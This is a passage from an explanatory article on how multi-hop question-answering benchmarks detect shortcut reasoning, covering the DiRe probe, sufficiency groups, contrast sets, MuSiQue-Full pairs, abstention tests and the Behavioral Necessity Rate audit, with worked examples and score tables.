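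The pattern was similar for a stricter score that requires both the right answer and the right supporting paragraphs. XLNet beat the RNN by 14 points on this score, but its remainder was only 3 points higher. XLNet's remainder ranged from 10.5 to 21.6 points across all the scores Trivedi and colleagues tried, including those for supporting facts alone. They concluded that most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA probably came from better disconnected reasoning.

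One objection is that XLNet was trained only on questions whose contexts contained both supporting paragraphs. If the unfamiliar input made it miss answers for reasons unrelated to joining facts, the DiRe score would be too low and the remainder too high.

To check this, Trivedi and colleagues used inoculation, a method from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) that gives a trained model a little further training on examples of the new kind before testing it on them. If the model's score on the new examples recovers quickly and it still does well on the original data, the original training set probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the model has a weakness that a little more training doesn't fix. If its score on the original data falls, that suggests the two kinds of data reward different behaviour.

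Liu and colleagues found that extra training closed some performance gaps but not others. In their tests on natural language inference, one model did badly when the test sentences ended with a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true", but training on 100 such examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its scores on the altered and original data. Training on misspelled sentences hardly helped. On questions about numbers, 100 training examples closed the whole gap for one model, but it then did worse on the original data. It had probably not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules could answer over 80% of those questions correctly.

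As in the numerical case, too much training on partial contexts could teach a model new shortcuts, which would make the DiRe score too high for the original model. Trivedi and colleagues therefore tested XLNet with no training on the probe data, after training on 1% of it, and after training on 5%. The results varied only slightly, and the reported scores are averages of the three. So neither confusion nor newly learned shortcuts seem to have affected XLNet's score much, although 5% is a small amount and might not have removed all the confusion.

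In another experiment from the paper, Trivedi and colleagues made three copies of each question, deleted a random distractor from each, and gave XLNet credit only if it got all three right. Its exact-match scores barely fell, which suggests that the loss of text alone wasn't the problem either.

The DiRe probe was also tested on a model that cannot join facts, a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, much like single-paragraph BERT, and then ranks the paragraphs. It scored 67.4 answer F1 with the full context and almost the same on the probe, so the difference was close to zero, as it should be.

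For answers, this result follows almost directly from the model's design. The model scores each paragraph separately, so deleting one doesn't change the scores of the other nine. The top-ranked paragraph in the full context is still present in at least one of the two runs and ranks highest there too, so the most confident answer across the two runs is the same as the full-context answer. A large difference would have pointed to an error in the probe. The check confirms that the probe detects a model that is disconnected by design. No matching check was run on a model known to join facts, which would show how large a remainder such a model leaves on HotpotQA.

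### Training a model on the probe

The DiRe probe can show how much of its score a particular model could have reached by disconnected reasoning. It can also show how high a model can score on the dataset if it uses disconnected reasoning as much as possible.

To measure what a model can score without joining facts, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on the whole set of partial contexts and tested it on partial contexts from other questions. They didn't take the minimum with a full-context score, because they trained this model only to do well on the probe. It scored 59.8 F1 for answers, 91.2 for supporting paragraphs and 75.7 for supporting sentences.

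The scores for supporting facts are more surprising, because researchers had proposed asking models to identify these facts as a safeguard against shortcuts. They assumed that a model that could identify both facts must have used both. But every HotpotQA context contains both, so a model only has to find the best match for each half of the question. The same paper proposes a test in which a fact may be missing, so the model also has to detect when one is. Trivedi and colleagues later used this dataset-level form of the probe to compare MuSiQue with older datasets.

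The DiRe paper describes training on the probe as giving an upper estimate of how far a model can cheat, but for answers the estimate is too low. XLNet reading one paragraph at a time scored about 67 on the same probe, while the version trained on the probe scored 59.8. This may be because partial contexts without the answer had no target answer in training, so the model never learned to be less confident when the answer was missing. Combining the two runs could then easily select a wrong answer. The model that ranks single paragraphs, by contrast, had learned to put those with the answer first. Whatever the reason, 59.8 is better understood as a minimum for what disconnected reasoning can score on HotpotQA, and a stronger model might score higher.

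The paper thus contains three different estimates of how much XLNet gained by reading the paragraphs together:

| Comparison | Answer F1 | Gap to XLNet's 71.9 |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet reading one paragraph at a time | 67.4 | 4.5 |
| XLNet trained on the probe | 59.8 | 12.1 |
| DiRe score of the ordinary XLNet | 54.4 | 17.5 |

Only the gap of 17.5 describes the ordinary XLNet's behaviour question by question. The other two gaps compare it with models trained to do something else. But the spread is too large to treat 17.5 as a precise measure of joint reasoning.

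### Why the remainder is only an estimate

The remainder measures how many points a model loses when it can't see the facts together, not how often it joins them when it can. Results for people show that the two can differ widely. Graduate students in Min and colleagues' experiment scored only about five points lower without the linking paragraph. That experiment amounts to one of the probe's two runs, so the students' remainder could be larger than five points. Even so, it might well be smaller than XLNet's 17.5, which clearly wouldn't mean that the students were worse at joining two facts.

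Comparison questions also raise the DiRe score through lucky guesses. They make up about 20% of HotpotQA and mostly have two possible answers. A model that always joined the facts correctly, and guessed when one was missing, would still give the right combined answer to these questions about half the time. This would add roughly 10 points to its DiRe score, even though it never used a shortcut with the full context.

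Parametric knowledge, meaning facts a model learned in training, has a similar effect. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the probe unfairly penalises a model that correctly connects one such fact with another from the text. For example, a model that learned in training that Thom Yorke sings for Radiohead can find his date of birth without the paragraph on the band. It has joined two facts, one from memory and one from the text, but the probe counts the answer as disconnected.

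For these reasons, joint reasoning can improve even when the remainder stays the same. Suppose an old model answers 60 of 100 questions, 42 of which it can also answer from partial contexts, so its remainder is 18. A new model answers the same 60 and another 12, which it gets by joining facts. It is also better at guessing, so it can now answer 12 of the 18 questions in the old model's remainder from partial contexts. Its own remainder is 72 − 54 = 18, even if it joined facts on 30 questions and the old model did so on only 18.

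XLNet's improvement over the RNN could in principle have come from this. The simpler explanation is that XLNet was mostly better at matching questions to single paragraphs, since a version that could do only that scored 67.4. Trivedi and colleagues are therefore probably right about where most of the points came from, but the probe alone doesn't establish it.

Other errors make the remainder too large. As the bridge question showed, a wrong answer with high confidence can hide a shortcut. A model can also fail on a partial context because the input is unfamiliar. A model that needs both paragraphs but never joins them will also fail the probe.

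Later uses of the probe show how much the result depends on the set-up. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, ran it on several models, including XLNet, as part of a proposal for reducing disconnected reasoning. They selected the most relevant paragraphs before giving them to the model, and used the probe data only for testing, with no inoculation. Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023), in *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, used it on models that write their answers instead of selecting words from the text. FiD writes only the answer. Path-FiD first writes the titles of the paragraphs it relies on, and SeqGraph also uses the hyperlinks between paragraphs.

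| Model | Tested by | Full context, answer F1 | DiRe score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | Trivedi and colleagues | 71.9 | 54.4 | 17.5 |
| XLNet | Guo and colleagues | 76.2 | 50.3 | 25.9 |
| BERT | Guo and colleagues | 74.2 | 47.5 | 26.7 |
| FiD (base) | Ramesh and colleagues | 75.2 | 51.1 | 24.1 |
| Path-FiD (base) | Ramesh and colleagues | 75.7 | 45.5 | 30.2 |
| SeqGraph (base) | Ramesh and colleagues | 77.6 | 44.7 | 32.9 |

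The two XLNet results differ by more than eight points, even though they come from the same dataset and the same kind of model. That gap is nearly three times the 3-point gain in joint reasoning that Trivedi and colleagues reported between the RNN and XLNet, so comparing results across papers is risky. It is safer to compare models within one paper, where the set-up is the same for all of them.

The choice of metric matters even more for supporting paragraphs. Guo and colleagues subtract the DiRe score from the full score and call the difference "real multi-hop reasoning". When XLNet selects supporting paragraphs, its full score is 96.5 F1 and its DiRe score is 75.0, a difference of 21.5 points. By exact match, the scores are 91.8 and 14.5, a difference of 77.3. Both differences are for the same model on the same questions, so they can't both measure how much multi-hop reasoning it did.

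The model had probably learned to mark two paragraphs every time, so when only one supporting paragraph was left, it marked that one and a distractor. If the distractor was the same in both runs, the union has three paragraphs, two of them right, which gives an F1 of 0.8. If the distractors were different, the F1 is 0.67. Exact match is 0 in both cases. The low exact-match score would then mostly result from always marking two paragraphs, the sort of problem that inoculation can fix.

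Ramesh and colleagues interpret the lower DiRe scores of Path-FiD and SeqGraph as a sign of less disconnected reasoning. That may be correct, but these models have to name the paragraphs they used before they answer, and the probe removes one of those paragraphs. Naming a wrong one could lead to a wrong answer, so a model more prone to this error would have a lower DiRe score even if it took just as many shortcuts. In one example from Ramesh and colleagues, Path-FiD makes a similar error even with the full context. The question is about the executive producer of a film with a score by Jerry Goldsmith, and the model starts from *L.A. Confidential* instead of *Alien* and ends with the wrong person.

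Researchers have since applied the idea to general-purpose language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), Meta's open model Llama-2-13B scored 44.2 on 5,000 questions without the bridging paragraph. This test uses only one of the probe's two runs, so a wrong answer from the other run cannot replace a right one. Tao and colleagues also delete supporting facts in their 2026 audit of newer models, but they compare the effect with that of deleting background text as a control.

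## How do tests check whether a model notices a missing fact?

The DiRe probe detects when a model can still reach the right answer after a researcher removes a supporting fact. In the same paper, Trivedi and colleagues proposed another test, called contrastive support sufficiency, in which the model also has to judge whether the context contains enough information to answer the question. The model sees several versions of the same context, some with every supporting fact and some with facts missing, and has to tell them apart.

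A model that uses disconnected reasoning never connects two facts, so it treats each one the same way whether or not the other is present. The test relies on this weakness. If a researcher removes the cold war fact from the context for the question about India, a disconnected model uses the distractor about a war that began in 1950 instead. It has one fact for each half of the question, so it classifies the context as sufficient. A model that compared the years would detect that 1950 doesn't match the year of India's independence and classify the context as insufficient.

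### Three versions of each question

Trivedi and colleagues turned every HotpotQA question into a group of three versions. For the cold war question, with ten paragraphs as in HotpotQA, the group would look like this:

| Removed from the context | Supporting facts left | Distractors left | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distractor, chosen at random | Cold war, India | 7 | Sufficient |
| The cold war fact | India | 8 | Insufficient |
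| The India fact | Cold war | 8 | Insufficient |

The sufficient version omits one distractor so that all three versions have nine paragraphs. Otherwise it would have ten, and a model could get every label right by counting paragraphs.

The model receives each version separately and doesn't know which ones belong together. It labels each one sufficient or insufficient, and for the sufficient version it must also give the answer and the supporting facts. Trivedi and colleagues trained their models on groups made from HotpotQA's training questions. They left out half of the insufficient versions because the groups contain twice as many of these as sufficient ones.

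Equal paragraph counts don't remove every cue. The sufficient version still has one more supporting paragraph and one fewer distractor than the others, which could reveal the label if supporting paragraphs look different from distractors. In HotpotQA they do to some extent, as the context-only model showed. Paragraphs also vary in length, so the versions can differ in word count. Lei and Liu (2026) used a stricter control in *SELD*, a study of what goes missing when software shortens a model's context. They paired each context that had missing evidence with one that kept all the evidence and had exactly the same number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

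### Seven versions for three facts

If a question has three supporting facts, a researcher can remove any one or any two, which gives six insufficient versions and leaves one sufficient version with all three. Suppose the context for the invented question about *The Salt Road* has ten paragraphs. The researcher picks two distractors at random, then drops both from the sufficient version, one from each version missing one fact, and neither from the versions missing two, so that every version has eight paragraphs.

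| Supporting facts kept | Distractors dropped | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship, birthplace, mayor | 2 | Sufficient |
| Authorship, birthplace | 1 | Insufficient |
| Authorship, mayor | 1 | Insufficient |
| Birthplace, mayor | 1 | Insufficient |
| Authorship | 0 | Insufficient |
| Birthplace | 0 | Insufficient |
| Mayor | 0 | Insufficient |

The model described earlier, which picks the only author whose birthplace is in the context, never uses the authorship fact. It therefore labels the context sufficient when only the birthplace and mayor facts remain. A test that omits this version could miss the shortcut, because none of the other five insufficient versions is sure to reveal it.

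A question with n facts has 2^n − 1 versions, one for each non-empty combination of facts, so a four-fact question has 15. The insufficient versions are the same partial contexts that the DiRe probe uses, apart from the dropped distractors, but the model now has to recognise them as partial.

### One wrong label scores zero

Trivedi and colleagues score each question's group of versions together. If the model gets any sufficiency label in the group wrong, it scores 0 for the question. If all the labels are right, it gets the usual score for its answer to the sufficient version. Any answers to the insufficient versions don't count.

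Four systems would do as follows on the bonobo question:

| System | Both facts present | Lomako paragraph removed | Bonobo paragraph removed | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the two facts | Sufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | 1 |
| Looks for an animal with a former name | Sufficient | Sufficient (wrong) | Insufficient | 0 |
| Checks for each paragraph separately | Sufficient | Insufficient | Insufficient | 1 |
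| Always answers "sufficient" | Sufficient | Sufficient (wrong) | Sufficient (wrong) | 0 |

The system that takes the animal shortcut gets two of the three labels right, so it would score 67% if the versions were averaged, but it scores zero under the group rule. The system that checks separately for a paragraph about Lomako and a paragraph about a renamed animal still gets full marks, although it never connects the two.

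The sufficiency label is also fairer than the DiRe probe to models that remember facts. The probe penalises a model for already knowing who sings for Radiohead. In the sufficiency test, the same model can still get full marks by reporting that the paragraph on the band is missing, which requires it to distinguish what it remembers from what the context contains.

### What guessing earns

A model that always gives the same answer, whether "sufficient" or "insufficient", scores 0. A model that labels each version "sufficient" at random with probability q, independently of the others, does slightly better. To pass a two-fact group, it must label the one sufficient version "sufficient" and both insufficient versions "insufficient", which has probability q(1 − q)^2. For a group with m insufficient versions, the probability is q(1 − q)^m, which is highest when q = 1/(m + 1).

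| Group | Chance of passing | Best q | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair: one sufficient, one insufficient | q(1 − q) | 1/2 | 25% |
| Two facts: one sufficient, two insufficient | q(1 − q)^2 | 1/3 | 14.8% |
| Three facts: one sufficient, six insufficient | q(1 − q)^6 | 1/7 | 5.7% |

Even then, a model that guesses scores only if it also answers correctly. If its answer score is 67 F1, the best guessing strategy would score about 10 points on two-fact groups.

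The rule also penalizes occasional mistakes heavily. If a model gets 90% of the labels right and its errors are independent, it passes 0.9^3 = 73% of two-fact groups and 0.9^7 = 48% of three-fact groups. Its group score is much lower for questions with more facts, even though it judges each version equally well.

Real errors are rarely independent, and the group score depends on how they fall. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out the range for pairs. In 100 pairs, a model with 90% accuracy makes 20 errors. If each error falls in a different pair, the model passes 80 pairs, and if the errors always come two to a pair, it passes 90. The same reasoning gives the range for larger groups:

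| Versions per group | Errors in 100 groups | Passed if errors are spread out | Passed if errors are independent | Passed if errors are clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 30 | 70% | 73% | 90% |
| 7 | 70 | 30% | 48% | 90% |

Errors may cluster because some questions are harder than others, which makes the group score higher than it would be if errors were independent. A bias towards one label lowers the score. A model that always answers "sufficient" gets half the labels in a set of pairs right, so it would pass 25% of the pairs if its errors were independent, but it passes none because it gets exactly one version in every pair wrong.

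### The same rule in contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the same all-or-nothing rule to a wider range of tasks. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly changed copies of it, most of which have a different correct answer. A model passes only if it gets the original and all the copies right.

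One of Gardner and colleagues' ten datasets tests grammatical parsing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, that phrase belongs to "demanded". The tested parser placed 64.7% of such phrases correctly in the original sentences and 46.0% in the changed ones, but it got both right for only 17.3% of the pairs. If the errors had been independent, it would have got both right for about 30%. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser mostly followed a fixed preference for one of the two words and ignored the rest of the phrase.

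Johnson and Marasović compared this result with one from the reading dataset ROPES, where a model passed almost the same share of pairs, 17.6%. That model answered only about 40% of individual examples correctly, so it would have passed about 16% of pairs if its errors were independent. The parser was more accurate on individual examples but much less consistent than its accuracy would suggest. A group score is therefore easier to interpret alongside accuracy on individual examples. Johnson and Marasović caution that their comparison treats all examples as equally difficult, which they are not.

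Gardner and colleagues wrote their changed examples by hand because they thought automatic methods would struggle. A program that can reliably change the right answer usually has to be able to do the task already. Sufficiency groups avoid this problem because the dataset's makers have already marked the facts whose removal should change the label. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can show that a model doesn't follow the right rule, but can't show that it does, because no set contains every possible change. The system that checks separately for Lomako and the renamed animal is an example from a sufficiency group.

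### Does grouping lower scores by itself?

A model's group score cannot exceed its score on the sufficient versions alone, so some drop is expected. Trivedi and colleagues considered the objection that their test might look harder only because a model has to be right three times.

The control experiment used three copies of each question, each missing a random distractor, and XLNet's exact-match scores barely fell. On the real sufficiency groups, they fell by about 18 points. Requiring three correct outputs therefore isn't enough to explain the drop.

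However, the control doesn't fully answer the objection. The three copies are almost identical, so a model that gets one right will usually get the others right. In a sufficiency group, the model has to give different labels to different versions, so its errors are less likely to coincide. A model that joined facts correctly but misjudged one label in ten would lose about a quarter of its groups if those errors were independent. Some of XLNet's fall could therefore come from difficulty judging sufficiency, even on questions where it did join the facts.

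Trivedi and colleagues reply that a model that needs both facts would naturally notice when one was missing. They also estimated that wrong sufficiency labels would lower a person's exact match score by only about 6 points. That estimate assumes the person makes no other mistakes in judging sufficiency, and the researchers did not have people label whole groups. Still, the estimate makes it unlikely that wrong labels caused most of the 18-point fall.

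### How a model passes by counting

The version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time fell from 67.4 answer F1 on the original questions to 44.1 on the sufficiency groups. The 23-point drop shows that the new test is harder for a model that can't join facts, but 44.1 is still more than four times what the model would have scored with the best random guessing of labels.

As the model reads each paragraph, it estimates whether that paragraph is a supporting fact. Trivedi and colleagues labeled the context "sufficient" if the model marked more than one paragraph as supporting, and "insufficient" otherwise. This counting rule works because every HotpotQA question has exactly two supporting paragraphs. It needs no training on sufficiency labels and no comparison between paragraphs.

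On the bonobo question, such a model can recognise the Lomako paragraph by the reserve's name and the bonobo paragraph by the words about a former name. If either is removed, it should find only one match and correctly report that the context is insufficient. Counting fails when a distractor resembles the missing paragraph. On the cold war question, the model could mistake the paragraph about the war that began in 1950 for the missing one, count two supporting facts and give the wrong label. How well a model can do by counting therefore depends on the distractors, as it did with the original shortcuts.

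If the model was equally likely to label all three versions of a question correctly whether or not it knew the answer, the fall from 67.4 to 44.1 means that it did so for about 65% of the questions. This figure is rough because knowing the answer and labelling the versions correctly probably go together to some extent, but it suggests that recognising each half of the evidence separately was often sufficient.

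### A probe for the new test

Trivedi and colleagues anticipated this and built a second probe, which measures how well a model can do on the sufficiency groups by disconnected reasoning. For two facts, it also has three versions:

| Removed from the context | Supporting facts left | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The cold war fact and one distractor | India | Partial support |
| The India fact and one distractor | Cold war | Partial support |
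| Both supporting facts | None | No support |

All three versions have eight paragraphs. If a model can detect the India fact and the cold war fact, each without the other, and recognise when both are missing, it can label the ordinary group by checking for each fact separately and adding up the results. The version with no support is necessary because a model could otherwise pass by answering "partial support" every time.

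One wrong label gives 0. If all three are right, the researcher scores the two partial versions as in the ordinary DiRe probe.

XLNet trained on this probe scored 40.7 F1, compared with 59.8 on the corresponding probe for the original HotpotQA, so the change to sufficiency groups cut the dataset's DiRe score by 19 points. Scores that include supporting facts also fell, and the reductions across all measures ranged from 12 to 26 points.

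Trivedi and colleagues present 40.7 as an upper estimate of what disconnected reasoning can score on the new test. This estimate is too low, as it was for the original probe, because the one-paragraph model scored 44.1 without being able to join anything. The two results are closer on how much the groups helped, with the trained XLNet losing 32% of its score and the one-paragraph model losing 35%. Disconnected reasoning could thus still achieve about two thirds of its earlier score.

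Sufficiency groups still reduced disconnected reasoning more than an earlier remedy by Jiang and Bansal, who added misleading paragraphs to HotpotQA, like the invented one about the "World's Best Defender". On a score that requires both the answer and the supporting sentences, XLNet reached 47 F1 by disconnected reasoning on Jiang and Bansal's version of the dataset and 36 on the sufficiency groups. When Trivedi and colleagues made sufficiency groups from Jiang and Bansal's version, the score fell to 33. Combining the methods helps because misleading paragraphs give a counting model more chances to find a false replacement for the missing fact.

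### Pairs in MuSiQue-Full

The MuSiQue scores reported so far are for MuSiQue-Ans, the set of answerable questions. Trivedi and colleagues also published MuSiQue-Full, which pairs each of these questions with an unanswerable version that differs only in its context.

One test makes a question unanswerable by picking one of its hops at random and keeping the answer to that hop out of the context. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" has two hops. The first president was Sam Nujoma, and Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. If the first hop is picked, no paragraph in the unanswerable version may mention Sam Nujoma. Distractor paragraphs then fill the context to the usual total of 20.

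The earlier HotpotQA test deleted only the paragraph that the dataset marks as supporting, so a second copy of the evidence could remain among the distractors. The MuSiQue method also removes such copies if they use the same name. However, it can remove more than one supporting fact. For example, a paragraph about Nujoma's successor would normally mention Nujoma, so excluding paragraphs that contain his name probably removes both supporting paragraphs.

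Pairs take less computation than full groups. MuSiQue's development set has 1,252 questions with two hops, 760 with three and 405 with four. Testing them all takes 4,834 contexts with pairs and 15,151 with full groups. But a pair tests only one randomly chosen hop, so a model that ignores one fact of a four-hop question can pass if the pair tests a different hop. Over many questions, the model should still lose points.

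The scoring rule is the same as for HotpotQA's groups. If the model misjudges either version, it scores 0 for the pair, and otherwise it gets its answer score on the answerable version. These are the results on the test set, in answer F1:

| Model | Answerable questions only | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 20 paragraphs together | 40.7 | 24.0 |
| Selects several paragraphs, then reads them together | 52.3 | 34.8 |
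| Answers hop by hop, reading all paragraphs | 46.4 | 32.2 |
| Answers hop by hop, selecting paragraphs | 49.0 | 32.2 |
| Reads one paragraph | 35.7 | 2.3 |
| Context only | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Question only | 4.6 | 0.0 |

On the pairs, the four models that can combine paragraphs lost 14 to 18 points and kept roughly 60% to 70% of their scores, while the one-paragraph model kept only 6%. The one-paragraph model had come within five points of the weakest of the four on the answerable questions alone, so the pairs separate the two kinds of model far more clearly.

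Under this rule, the question-only model has to score 0.0. The question is identical in both versions, so the model always gives them the same label and gets one wrong. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3. If it had tossed a coin for each label, it would have passed a quarter of the pairs and scored about 9, so it probably also gave both versions the same label in most cases.

That makes the figure hard to compare with the 44.1 on HotpotQA. There, the one-paragraph model read every paragraph in turn and counted the ones that seemed to be supporting facts. On MuSiQue, it selected one paragraph and read only that, so it could not count them. The results for the restricted models in the table don't show how far counting would get on MuSiQue-Full. Counting should be harder there, because questions need two to four facts and the distractors are supporting paragraphs from other questions. Even so,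 the fall to 2.3 shows only that one paragraph is not enough to pass the pairs.

The supporting-paragraph scores give some idea of how often the better models passed a pair, meaning they judged both versions correctly. The model that selects several paragraphs scored 75.2 F1 for identifying supporting paragraphs on the answerable questions and 42.1 on the pairs. It must have passed at least 42% of the pairs, since no pair can earn more than full marks. If it found supporting paragraphs at least as well in the pairs it passed as in the rest, it passed at most 56%. Random guessing passes at most 25%. To check the labels, one of the researchers judged 50 single versions by hand and agreed with the dataset on 45. If that person were 90% accurate and made independent errors, they would pass about 81% of pairs.

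The hop-by-hop models are designed to detect a missing fact. They split the question into simple questions, answer them in order and put each answer into the next question. They classify the context as sufficient only if they find enough evidence for every hop. Yet they scored slightly lower on the pairs than the model that selects paragraphs and reads them together. Some of their errors came from splitting the question incorrectly. When Trivedi and colleagues supplied the correct hops, the better hop-by-hop model gained 7.3 points on the pairs but was still far less accurate than a person.

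Language models that know many facts from training also complicate these tests. Lei and Liu ran four of them, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the development pairs of MuSiQue-Full. When a model answered a question correctly with the answerable context, it gave the same answer with the unanswerable context 18% to 22% of the time. Because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model noticed the missing evidence, the pair rule also requires the model to judge the context.

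### Abstaining instead of labelling

General-purpose language models can decline to answer, so researchers don't need to train them to produce a separate label. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 pairs of contexts from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. In one context of each pair, they replaced a supporting fact with an irrelevant one. They told 39 language models to answer only from the context and to reply "I don't know" if the context was not enough. A model passes a pair if it answers correctly from the full context and abstains when the fact is missing.

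| Model | Right answer, full context | Abstains, fact replaced | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with thinking | 84.0% | 67.8% | 55.3% | 57.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.5% | 61.2% | 49.6% | 51.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 66.9% | 78.1% | 49.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking | 86.1% | 20.9% | 16.6% | 18.0% |

"Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Qwen3.6-27B had the highest answer accuracy of all 39 models on these questions, but it passed only about one pair in six because it rarely abstained. Olmo-3.1-32B answered far fewer questions correctly than Gemma-4-31B but passed almost as many pairs. The scores for these four models are slightly below what independent errors would give. This would be expected if the questions a model tends to answer from the full context are also the ones it tends to answer from the partial context.

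*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) extends the pair to four contexts with increasing amounts of evidence: no useful support, partial support, just enough support, and enough support plus extra material. Its main measure, flip accuracy, gives credit only if the context with just enough support is the first in which the model prefers answering to abstaining. The model must therefore abstain twice and then answer, so random guessing has at most a 14.8% chance of earning credit, as with a two-fact group.

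A language model with 3 billion parameters trained only to answer had the best ordinary answer score but a flip accuracy of 0, because it answered at every level. Training it on the full series of contexts, with an extra penalty for switching at the wrong level, raised flip accuracy to 80.7%. A simpler method that taught the model to produce a rejection marker reached 78.1%, so most of the gain came from including insufficient contexts in training.

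The series includes only one partial context per question, so it is less demanding than a full group. Sato and colleagues also rejected any series in which an insufficient context leaked the answer. If this rule excluded every insufficient context containing the answer's words, the bonobo paragraph could never appear without the Lomako paragraph. A model that looks only for an animal with a former name would then abstain and answer at the right levels.

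## Do current language models still answer when a supporting fact is removed?

Current language models usually still answer when a supporting fact is removed. Tao and colleagues took questions that three current language models had answered correctly and removed the supporting facts one at a time. On three standard datasets, 73% to 83% of the answers stayed correct on average. The models did not have to judge whether the context was sufficient.

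### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

The measure behind these figures is the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR), the average share of removals that lose the right answer. To compute it, a researcher gives the model every question with the full context and sets aside the ones it gets wrong, since they have no right answer to lose. For each remaining question, she removes one supporting fact, asks again, restores the fact and removes the next. The formula is:

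BNR = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ (1/kᵢ) × Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

N is the number of questions the model answered correctly with the full context, and kᵢ is the number of supporting facts for question i. Dᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question i correctly without fact h, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model answers these three invented questions correctly with the full context:

| Question | Facts | Removals that lose the answer | Share |
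|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the designer of the Tarn Bridge born? | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Who is the mayor of the town where the author of *The Salt Road* was born? | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |
| When did the ferry company that serves the birthplace of the composer of *Grey Harbour* open? | 4 | 4 | 100% |

BNR is the average of the last column, (0 + 33.3 + 100) / 3 = 44.4%. The model lost the answer in five of the nine removals, or 55.6%, but BNR averages within each question first so that questions with more supporting facts don't count for more. A BNR of 100% means the model needs every supporting fact for every question it gets right, while 0% means it still gets those questions right when any single fact is removed.

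BNR leaves out the questions a model can't answer, so a model could have a high BNR and still get most questions wrong. Tao and colleagues therefore also report accuracy with the full context.

### The 2026 audit

Tao and colleagues used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They added 300 each from FalseCoTQA, which Serbanescu and colleagues published in 2025, and the version of HotpotQA from *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. To discourage shortcuts, both of these datasets add chains of paragraphs that resemble the real chain but lead to a wrong answer.

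The models tested were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They were instructed to answer from the passages and output only the answer. The instructions did not include an option to decline, so a model may have guessed even when it detected that a fact was missing. A language model graded the answers against the reference, accepting paraphrases but giving no credit for partly correct answers.

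As a control, each model also answered the questions after about the same amount of background text was deleted instead of the supporting fact. In a more detailed check on MuSiQue, the control text came from outside all the supporting paragraphs, and its length was within five tokens or 5% of the supporting text's, whichever was larger. The control text could come from several places, so this check matched the amount of deleted text but not its position.

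These are the averages for the three models:

| Dataset | Full context | Control deletion | One fact removed | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% | 43.5% |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

The models differed little. On MuSiQue, for example, their BNRs ranged from 25.2% to 28.9%.

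On the three standard datasets, the control deletion changed accuracy by half a point or less. The detailed check on MuSiQue counted only questions that a model had got right. Models kept about 97% of those answers after a control deletion, compared with 73% to 76% after a supporting paragraph was removed. So deleting any text of that length would probably have produced about 3 points of the MuSiQue BNR. On FalseCoTQA, the control deletion lowered accuracy by 4 points on average and by 7 points for DeepSeek. Some of that dataset's BNR must therefore come from answers that change easily, whatever text is deleted.

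BNR is slightly higher than the relative fall in accuracy. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 69.7%, a relative loss of 14%, but BNR is 16.6%. They differ because the models sometimes answered a question incorrectly with the full context but correctly once a fact was removed. Those answers raise the accuracy after a removal but don't count toward BNR.

The lowest BNR values, 6.6% to 8.1%, came from 81 selected questions in FRAMES, a dataset whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles. The models answered about 98% of these questions correctly with the full context. FRAMES doesn't mark hops, so a language model inferred them. Each removal deleted only the text that stated one hop, and the rest of the article may sometimes have provided another way to reach the answer.

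The same models scored much higher, with an average BNR of 94.4%, on a version of the MuSiQue questions that Tao and colleagues rebuilt with invented names and competing chains.

### What would a reader of one paragraph score?

A BNR of 17% or 27% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Tao and colleagues don't give one, but it is easy to calculate for a system that has no outside knowledge and uses only the paragraph containing the answer, like the one that looks for an animal with a former name. On a k-hop question, this system fails when that paragraph is removed and still answers correctly after each of the other k − 1 removals. Its BNR is therefore 1/k, which is 50% for two hops, 33% for three and 25% for four.

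Of the 790 MuSiQue questions, 430 have two hops, 244 have three and 116 have four. The one-paragraph reader would score:

(430 × 1/2 + 244 × 1/3 + 116 × 1/4) / 790 = 41.2%

The reader would score 50% on HotpotQA, where every question has two supporting paragraphs. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA have two or four supporting paragraphs, according to *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026). *SupportChain* (2026) used 1,000 of these questions, which averaged 2.47, so 23.5% of them had four. The reader would score about 44% on these 1,000 questions.

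| Dataset | One-paragraph reader | Observed BNR |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 41.2% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 50% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | about 44% | 17.0% |
| Plausible Distractors | 50% | 48.9% |

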